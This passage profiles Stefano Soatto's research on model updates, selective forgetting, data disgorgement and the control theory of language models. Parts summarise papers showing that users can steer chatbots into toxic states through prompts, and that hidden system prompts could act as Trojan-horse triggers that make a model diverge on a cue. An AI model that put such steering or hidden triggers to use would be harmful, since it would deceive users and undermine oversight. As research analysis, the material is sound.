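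According to Soatto, AWS deployed a first solution in 2020 and used parts of the research in Textract, Rekognition and two language services, Comprehend and Lex. He told ZDNet that customers could now adopt any later improvement without changing the programs that process the results. The published experiments don't support so strong a claim, since some negative flips always remained. They also covered only image classification. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that the method was not designed to preserve robustness, so an update may still make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

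Soatto grouped this work under the name "Graceful AI", for models that have to "play nicely with everything around them". In another Graceful AI project, his team asked how much a network's weights would change if one example were missing from the training data, which matters to anyone who wants to withdraw an example after training.

### Selective forgetting

Selective forgetting means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Soatto's work on it began at UCLA, with funding from US Army and Navy research offices. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates the problem with a fictional digit 6 that wants handwriting recognition systems to forget it. In the same example, the label for the digit 9 has already been removed from the list of possible answers, but the network may still hold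 information about nines that it cannot report.

Golatkar and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. Someone who can inspect every weight should be unable to tell the altered network from one that never saw the data. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights, and the comparison has to be between two probability distributions:

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ) = 0.

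Here w stands for the weights, D for all the training data and Dᵣ for the part to keep. S is the forgetting procedure, and S₀ is some procedure that does not use the forgotten data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart, and is zero only if they are identical.

Adding random noise to the weights can reduce this divergence. For example, a network with a single weight might have a value of 1.0 after training with the data and 1.2 without it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both values gives a divergence of 0.2² / (2 × 0.1²) = 2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Raising the standard deviation to 0.4 reduces the divergence to 0.125 nats. Enough noise would hide any difference, but it would also ruin the network. The procedure therefore minimises the loss on the retained data plus λ times the divergence, where λ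 sets how much accuracy to give up.

For simple models, Golatkar and colleagues derived a correction that moves the weights to the exact values they would have had if trained without the removed data. They could not compute it accurately enough for deep networks, so they left those weights in place and only added noise. The noise on each weight is proportional to F^(−1/4), where F is the Fisher information, calculated on the retained data. Achille and Soatto had used the same measure of sensitivity to study critical periods. A weight with a sixteenth of the Fisher information receives twice as much noise, so the noise mostly disrupts weights that have little effect on the model's output for the retained data.

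In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise ten celebrities and then had to forget 100 photographs of one of them.

| Network | Error on the 100 photographs (%) | Error on new photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Retrained without the 100 photographs | 15.3 | 10.3 |
| Trained further on the remaining photographs | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Person removed from the possible answers | 100.0 | 18.2 |
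| Noise added | 8.0 | 14.5 |

The target is the second row. A network never trained on these photographs still recognises most of them, because it has learned the person's face from other photographs. An error of 100 per cent is therefore a sign that the network's information about the photographs has been hidden rather than removed. Adding noise brought the network about halfway to the target but lowered its accuracy on new photographs by roughly four points.

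Error rates alone can mislead, so Golatkar and colleagues also timed how quickly each network relearned the forgotten images. Some methods that needed less computation, such as training on random labels, seemed to erase a whole class, but the networks relearned it almost at once, which suggests that the information was still there. Training on random labels also made the network's predictions for the forgotten images unusually uncertain. An attacker could use this to find out which images someone had wanted to remove.

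Unlike these methods, the noise procedure gives an upper limit on the information that remains. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, less than one nat was left. For the 100 photographs the limit was about 3,300 nats, and for a whole class of CIFAR-10 images about 458,000. The true amounts may be far lower, but limits this large cannot rule out a successful attack, because 0.69 nats are enough to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a network ever trained on certain images. The method also needs a pretrained network and works best when the data to be forgotten are a small part of the whole.

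### Model disgorgement

Modern language models are far larger than these networks. In *AI model disgorgement*, Achille, Michael Kearns, Carson Klingenberg of AWS and Soatto (2024) surveyed what a company could do if it found private, copyrighted, toxic or faulty material in the training data of such a model. Kearns is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon. In law, "disgorgement" means giving up improper gains. The Federal Trade Commission had already asked companies, including Amazon, to delete misused data and the products built on them, as Quach (2024) reported in *‘Disgorgement’*.

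Deleting the data and retraining the model is expensive. As with Textract, the retrained model will also make different mistakes and may disrupt the systems that depend on it. Selective forgetting avoids that, but the usual ways of estimating an example's influence are unreliable in large networks. Achille and colleagues therefore also considered what developers can do before or during training.

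| Method | When developers must act | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | after training | certain | cost and changed behaviour |
| Selective forgetting | after training | statistical | lost accuracy, hard to verify |
| Compartmentalisation | before training | certain | weaker or slower models |
| Differential privacy | during training | statistical | poor results on rare cases |
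| Dataset emulation | before the final training | certain | low quality of synthetic data |

Compartmentalisation means splitting the data into parts, called shards, training a small model on each and combining the models' answers. To remove a document, a company deletes or retrains only the model trained on it. In the earlier version of the survey, *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), the cheapest variant met a removal request at 0.3 per cent of the cost of full retraining, but made more errors than a single large model. A company could also put all the data from one licensed source into one shard and drop it when the licence expires. However, a model trained on a single uniform source tends to be biased, and if the unwanted data are in every shard, the company has to retrain everything.

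Differential privacy adds noise throughout training so that no single example has much effect on the result. Its strength depends on a parameter ε. An observer might test whether the model used a certain image, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If ε is 0.5, the observer will detect a real use at most e^0.5 × 5, or about 8 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. (This leaves out a second parameter, δ, which adds a little.) For a group of ten images, the exponent can grow tenfold, to 5, and the formula then gives a limit above 100 per cent, which guarantees no protection. An artist with hundreds of pictures in the data would need another method. The noise also suppresses what a model learns from rare examples, so the model may work badly for small groups of people.

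Dataset emulation replaces the original data with synthetic data that has the same general properties but is as far as possible from any original. The final model trains only on the synthetic set. In a test on photographs of flowers, a model trained this way was 52 per cent accurate, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on the originals. Achille and colleagues judged the method not yet usable for training. It also requires a definition of distance, which is contentious for images because two pictures can differ in every pixel and still look the same. A very broad definition would let the owner of one collection claim pictures that belong to others.

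None of the first four methods guarantees that a model will stop producing material like the data removed from it. If a sentence is the most likely answer to a question, a model may produce it even if it was not in its training data. A person who wants private data erased may accept this, but a copyright holder who objects to the output may not. Blocking such output could even weaken privacy, since the gaps would show what someone had removed.

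When Quach interviewed Soatto in May 2024, Amazon had not applied these methods to any commercial model, and he said it was "still early days". Kearns told her that European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted from storage, but that when he last checked, the law did not address models already trained on the data. That July, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed disgorgement and unlearning among the field's unsolved problems.

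## His public arguments about large language models and AI agents

Most of Soatto's arguments about language models go back to a distinction he learned in control theory between the system that produces the data and the model someone builds to describe it from those data. He thinks engineers and scientists grow up confusing the two.

### Models and the world

Soatto's essay *Solomonic learning*, which he wrote for Amazon Science, probably in late 2024, rejects naive realism as "scientifically indefensible". Naive realism is the philosophical term for an assumption engineers tend to make, that their models approach the one true description of the world as they improve. Soatto argues that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data equally well, so the data can never determine which one is true. His lab had earlier made much the same point about the film of the sea.

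A model can also do things that the system it describes cannot. Smoke never flows back into a chimney, but the lab could run its model of smoke backwards. Anders Lindquist and Picci, Soatto's teacher at Padova, had worked out in 1979 how to reverse such models. Soatto credits them with the equation that diffusion models now use to generate images.

He told ENGenuity in December 2024 that every person and every bot has a different representation of the world. Nobody can look inside anyone else's, he said, so they can compare representations only by communicating. He therefore thinks researchers should ask about alignment and explainability instead of truth.

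This is a good argument against expecting a model's internal variables to match things in the world, but it doesn't make all models that fit the past equally good. Two maps of a city can use different projections and still agree on which streets meet, and a driver with a wrong map will soon discover the error. Achille and Soatto (2022) had allowed for this kind of test in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, where they wrote that whatever the true world may be, it is the one that responds when an agent acts.

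In the same paper, Achille and Soatto asked whether a network can understand a concept, and whether anyone else could tell. A learner might go through a list of possible rules and always pick the first one that fits the examples so far. If 2, 4 and 8 belong to a set and 3 does not, it may pick "powers of two". When it learns that 6 also belongs, it switches to "even numbers", and if that is the correct rule, it never needs to switch again. By Achille and Soatto's definition, it has then understood the concept from finitely many examples. But an observer who sees only the examples and the guesses cannot know that this switch was the last, because the next example might refute the rule.

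They concluded that users have to keep testing. For identity checks against deepfakes, they favoured systems that choose their own measurements, because a system that only receives images always lags behind the forger. The result rules out certainty, but a long run of correct answers can still be good evidence if future questions resemble past ones, an assumption Soatto regards as an article of faith.

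In his keynote abstract for *Can a Neural Network Understand What's Real?*, Soatto said there are fundamental limits on how well outsiders can judge a model's truthfulness. He was more hopeful when he told ENGenuity that engineers can measure everything about models they have built, and that he sees a path to measuring the uncertainty of a single answer. Both claims can be true if such measurements provide a degree of confidence but never a guarantee.

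### Hallucination and alignment

Soatto defines a hallucination as an output that is likely according to the trained model but contradicts what an outside authority, which he calls an oracle, has declared true. An invented court case that reads like a real one would be an example. Every model that generates new data can hallucinate, and he argues that this ability is necessary for reasoning.

An example that he and Achille reproduce in later work helps show why. A language model is trying to find the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It tries x = 1, gets 52 and moves on. It then tries x = 2, gets 0, and can factor the rest to find the other zeros, 5 and −12. A model that could only repeat established facts could not have made the first guess, which was plausible but wrong, and would have had no way to begin.

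Soatto uses "alignment" to mean the process of controlling hallucinations. AI safety researchers usually use the word more broadly, to mean getting a system to pursue what people intend. By that definition, a system that states only facts is still misaligned if it pursues a goal that nobody wants.

His argument justifies wrong guesses made on the way to an answer, but not wrong statements in the final answer. In the polynomial example, anyone can also test the answer by substituting a value for x. Soatto acknowledges that outside formal subjects such as mathematics and code, the oracle is just an accepted body of knowledge, whose facts may contradict one another, as they can in law. Control is therefore hardest in the subjects where invented answers are hardest to detect.

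### Steering and observing a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It generates each token from the text in its context window, which then shifts to include the new token. This makes the model a dynamical system whose state is the text in the window, so control theorists can ask their usual questions about it.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. Because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, they considered only meanings, which they defined as sets of sentences that a trained model treats as equivalent. They concluded that a user with enough time and memory can steer a well-trained bot to any meaning, including a toxic one. The designer can also steer the bot, for example by adding prompts of their own, and should act before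 the conversation reaches a toxic state, much as a robot plans a path around an obstacle.

One consequence is that a bot trained only on harmless text is easier to corrupt, because it is worse at recognising toxic states. The proof rests on a postulate that Soatto and colleagues called the most fragile element of their analysis and could not test. Their analysis also excludes step-by-step reasoning by the models, so the theorem may not apply to current ones.

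In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) examined whether the models are observable, meaning that their internal state can be determined from their output. A train's position, for example, is not observable if only its speed is measured. They proved that once a model has written enough tokens to fill its context window, of any length, the window contains only the model's own output, so anyone who has read that output knows the whole state. If the opening prompt is also visible, the reader knows the state from the start.

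The result doesn't hold if the provider inserts a system prompt that the user can't see. Two copies of a model with different hidden prompts could give identical answers for months and then diverge when a certain name comes up. Liu and colleagues worried that someone could use a model as a Trojan horse in this way. The title includes "Feelings" because hidden states fit a simplified version of the American Psychological Association's definition. They raised the question of feelings partly in jest and did not suggest that language models are sentient.

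Someone who has the text and the weights can recompute everything that happens inside an observable model, but may still have no idea what it means.

### Two exam students

Inductive inference learns a general rule in advance, while transductive inference keeps the data and works out each answer when the question comes. Soatto compares them to two students. The inductive student studies the textbook, does all the practice problems and does well in the exam unless a question is unusual. The transductive student doesn't study, brings the textbook to the exam, searches it afresh for every question and can finish having learned nothing.

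Soatto argues that animals have to rely on induction because their memory is limited and they don't have time to review their past when a predator is near. Computers can store far more and take longer. Language models learn inductively, by predicting the next token, but can then work transductively when they reason about material in a prompt.

Doing both well requires two kinds of memory. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, keep recent text word for word but lose it once it leaves the model's context window. State-space models keep a summary of everything, but the summary fades. Soatto's team combined the two in B'MOJO, a family of architectures that keeps a fading summary and also stores selected older tokens verbatim, based on how much they differ from what the summary predicted. A Kalman filter uses this kind of prediction error to correct its estimate.

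Soatto then argues that if memory and computing power grow without limit, transduction leads to Solomonoff inference, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. This method considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, a procedure no computer can carry out in full. After 01010101, for example, the program "repeat 01" fits, and so do programs that print these eight digits followed by something else. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so "repeat 01" outweighs the others and the predicted next digit is 0.

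No method predicts better than this one, yet if an exam printed every question twice, it would do all the work twice. Soatto concludes that test scores cannot measure intelligence, since the best possible scorer has no insight and learns nothing. An obvious objection is that we can learn little about real machines, which have limited time, from a method with infinite resources. Soatto's next paper made time the central quantity.

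### Learning as saved time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, whose first version is dated 12 September 2025, Achille and Soatto consider only tasks with a way to check answers, such as writing code that must pass given tests. An agent can always solve such a task by trying every possible answer, so training isn't needed for accuracy and can only save time.

Leonid Levin and Solomonoff had shown that one universal solver can handle every task of this kind, within a time

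T(universal) ≤ 2^ℓ × T(best),

where T(best) is the time the best specialised program needs and ℓ is the length of that program in bits. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes a second, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, vastly longer than the age of the universe. Experience helps by making good programs shorter to describe. A mathematician who gives a frequent sequence of steps a name, such as "Cauchy–Schwarz inequality", can try it again in a single move.

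Their main theorem states how much time this saves:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Here h is the solution, D is the training data, and I is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Each bit halves the search time. If past data shorten the description by 20 bits, the search runs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times faster, so twelve days shrink to about one second. A good hint in a prompt works the same way, and Achille and Soatto calculate that a 10-bit hint makes the search about 1,024 times faster.

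Because language models are random, Achille and Soatto measure time with a quantity they call "proper time". They divide the number of steps on a path by the probability of taking it, and use the smallest result among the paths that reach the answer. Suppose the answer is an unknown string of 20 bits. A machine that guesses the first 5 bits has only 2¹⁵ strings left to try, but its guess is right in only one run out of 32. Its proper time is 2¹⁵ × 32 = 2²⁰, the same as for a machine that tries every string.

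The speed-up is limited by the complexity of whatever generated the data. If a 1,000-bit program could produce all the data, no amount of training would save more than 1,000 bits. Human text seems to have no such limit, so Achille and Soatto assume that the information shared by past and future text keeps growing with length. They then estimate that solutions 10,000 tokens long require about 100,000 tokens of training data. They admit that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch, partly because a fact must appear several times in training before it can be identified as useful.

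This reverses Soatto's earlier advice. His theory of representations penalised information in the weights to stop networks from memorising, whereas here a model should retain as much useful information as it can. The two positions are compatible because a checker catches the wrong answers that memorising might cause. However, selective forgetting would presumably be harder in a model designed to retain so much information.

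Researchers disagree about whether language models can compute everything a universal machine can. Achille and Soatto cite work on both sides, including *The Illusion of Computation*, a 2025 paper by Ali Borji and others. Their own claim is about an agent that wraps a search procedure around a model, since a model on its own may never finish running. In the journal version of March 2026, Achille and Soatto still call the restriction to checkable tasks "admittedly narrow". Most real problems also require learning what counts as a good answer, which the theory does not cover.

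### The savant regime

With unlimited time, a chess program needs no training, because it can examine every possible continuation. More generally, if an untrained search would take 2⁴⁰ steps, an agent allowed 2²⁰ steps must get at least 20 bits from its training data. With 2³⁰ steps, 10 bits are enough, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. The agent solves the task in all three cases, so its score doesn't show that it needs to learn less as its time limit rises. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime.

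On 25 February 2026, the day before his Princeton lecture, Soatto published the essay *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, in which he warned general readers that models become less insightful as they grow. In the lecture abstract, he described a point beyond which more resources improve benchmark scores while models learn less.

These statements go further than the theorem, which shows only that a model with enough time need not learn, though it still might. In the paper's illustration, which is a sketch and not a measurement of real models, the score has already reached its maximum when learning begins to fall. The score and learning could move in opposite directions across a mixture of tasks if extra computation solved the hard ones and made knowledge of the easy ones unnecessary. In practice, training also often favors using less time. Soatto notes that people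 who write example solutions for training keep them short, and developers of many reasoning models already reward shorter reasoning.

His remedy is to charge for time explicitly, by training a model to maximise

reward − λ × log(proper time),

where λ is the price of time. The right price depends on the situation. A zebra that drinks too long at a pond may be eaten, while one that leaves too soon goes thirsty. Soatto therefore wants users to be able to set the price.

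An agent also has to decide when to stop reasoning. Suppose another round takes compute worth 0.1 and has an even chance of producing a perfect answer, worth 1, or a worthless one. If the best answer so far is worth b, the expected gain is ½ × (1 − b), which exceeds 0.1 only while b is below 0.8. This calculation requires a forecast of the reward. *Re-FORC*, which Renos Zabounidis wrote with Soatto, Achille and others for a 2026 machine learning conference, is about making such forecasts. *PORA* (2026), another paper on when further reasoning is worthwhile, cites it.

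### AI Functions

Soatto presents AI Functions, a Python library that Amazon released the same week as the essay, as a way to apply these ideas. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Labs* includes it in a set of experimental projects connected with Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents. According to InfoQ (2026), early reactions focused on the robotics projects in the set and on how experimental the whole set was.

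In Strands Agents' *AI Functions*, a programmer writes the body of a function in ordinary language and adds conditions that the result must meet. One example function summarises a meeting in fewer than 50 words. Ordinary code counts the words, and a second AI function judges the style. If either check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times. Soatto calls this two-level control. The programmer plans in advance, and the checks provide feedback, as a thermostat does.

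The conditions play the role that the checker plays in the theory, so the results are only as reliable as the conditions. Another example imports invoices from files of any format and checks, among other things, that each price is a decimal number, so a price of 91.0 misread as 19.0 would pass. The library also makes modest use of the theory's emphasis on time by running all the checks in parallel and reporting every error at once, which reduces the number of retries.

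### Lookup tables and new proofs

In *Solomonic learning*, Soatto wrote that language models can in principle reason, but that "at present they appear to be mostly building ever bigger lookup tables". Research from the following year gives this some support. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes how Keyon Vafa of Harvard and three MIT researchers tested whether predictive models could apply what they had learned to a slightly different domain. In the examples they studied, the models mostly could not.

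The remark no longer describes the best models well. During 2026, AI systems settled open problems in mathematics with new proofs, which they could not have looked up in a table of known results.

Soatto's theory allows the reply that when a computer can check answers, a correct answer alone is not evidence of insight, because a blind search would eventually find it too. Mathematics is such a setting, since languages like Lean let a computer verify each step of a proof. Judging insight there also requires knowing how much computation the answer took.

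Soatto's own formula limits how far that reply can go. Suppose a blind search for a proof would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the model's developer could run only 2¹⁰⁰. If the model finds the proof, it must have drawn at least 900 bits of useful information from its training. Brute force cannot find long proofs, so by the standard of *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, a model that finds one has learned a great deal.

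The theory also weakens "lookup table" as a criticism. Achille and Soatto point out that an animal may do better to remember how fast a feather falls than to work it out from physical laws, even though the remembered speed would be wrong in a vacuum. Stored facts and general methods both count as learning if they save time on new tasks. They recommend building something close to a table of methods that a model can recombine.

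### Education and risk

Soatto told ENGenuity that the future of AI was "bright", but he was more worried about students. He fears that a transitional generation may find its education out of date very quickly, and advises students not to assume that what they learn will still be valid in a few years, even if it seems solid. He said that methods and ways of thinking are still worth learning.

The dangers he discusses in his technical papers are mostly forms of misuse, such as steering a chatbot into toxic states or hiding instructions in it. In the interview and his two Amazon Science essays, he takes no position on extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.
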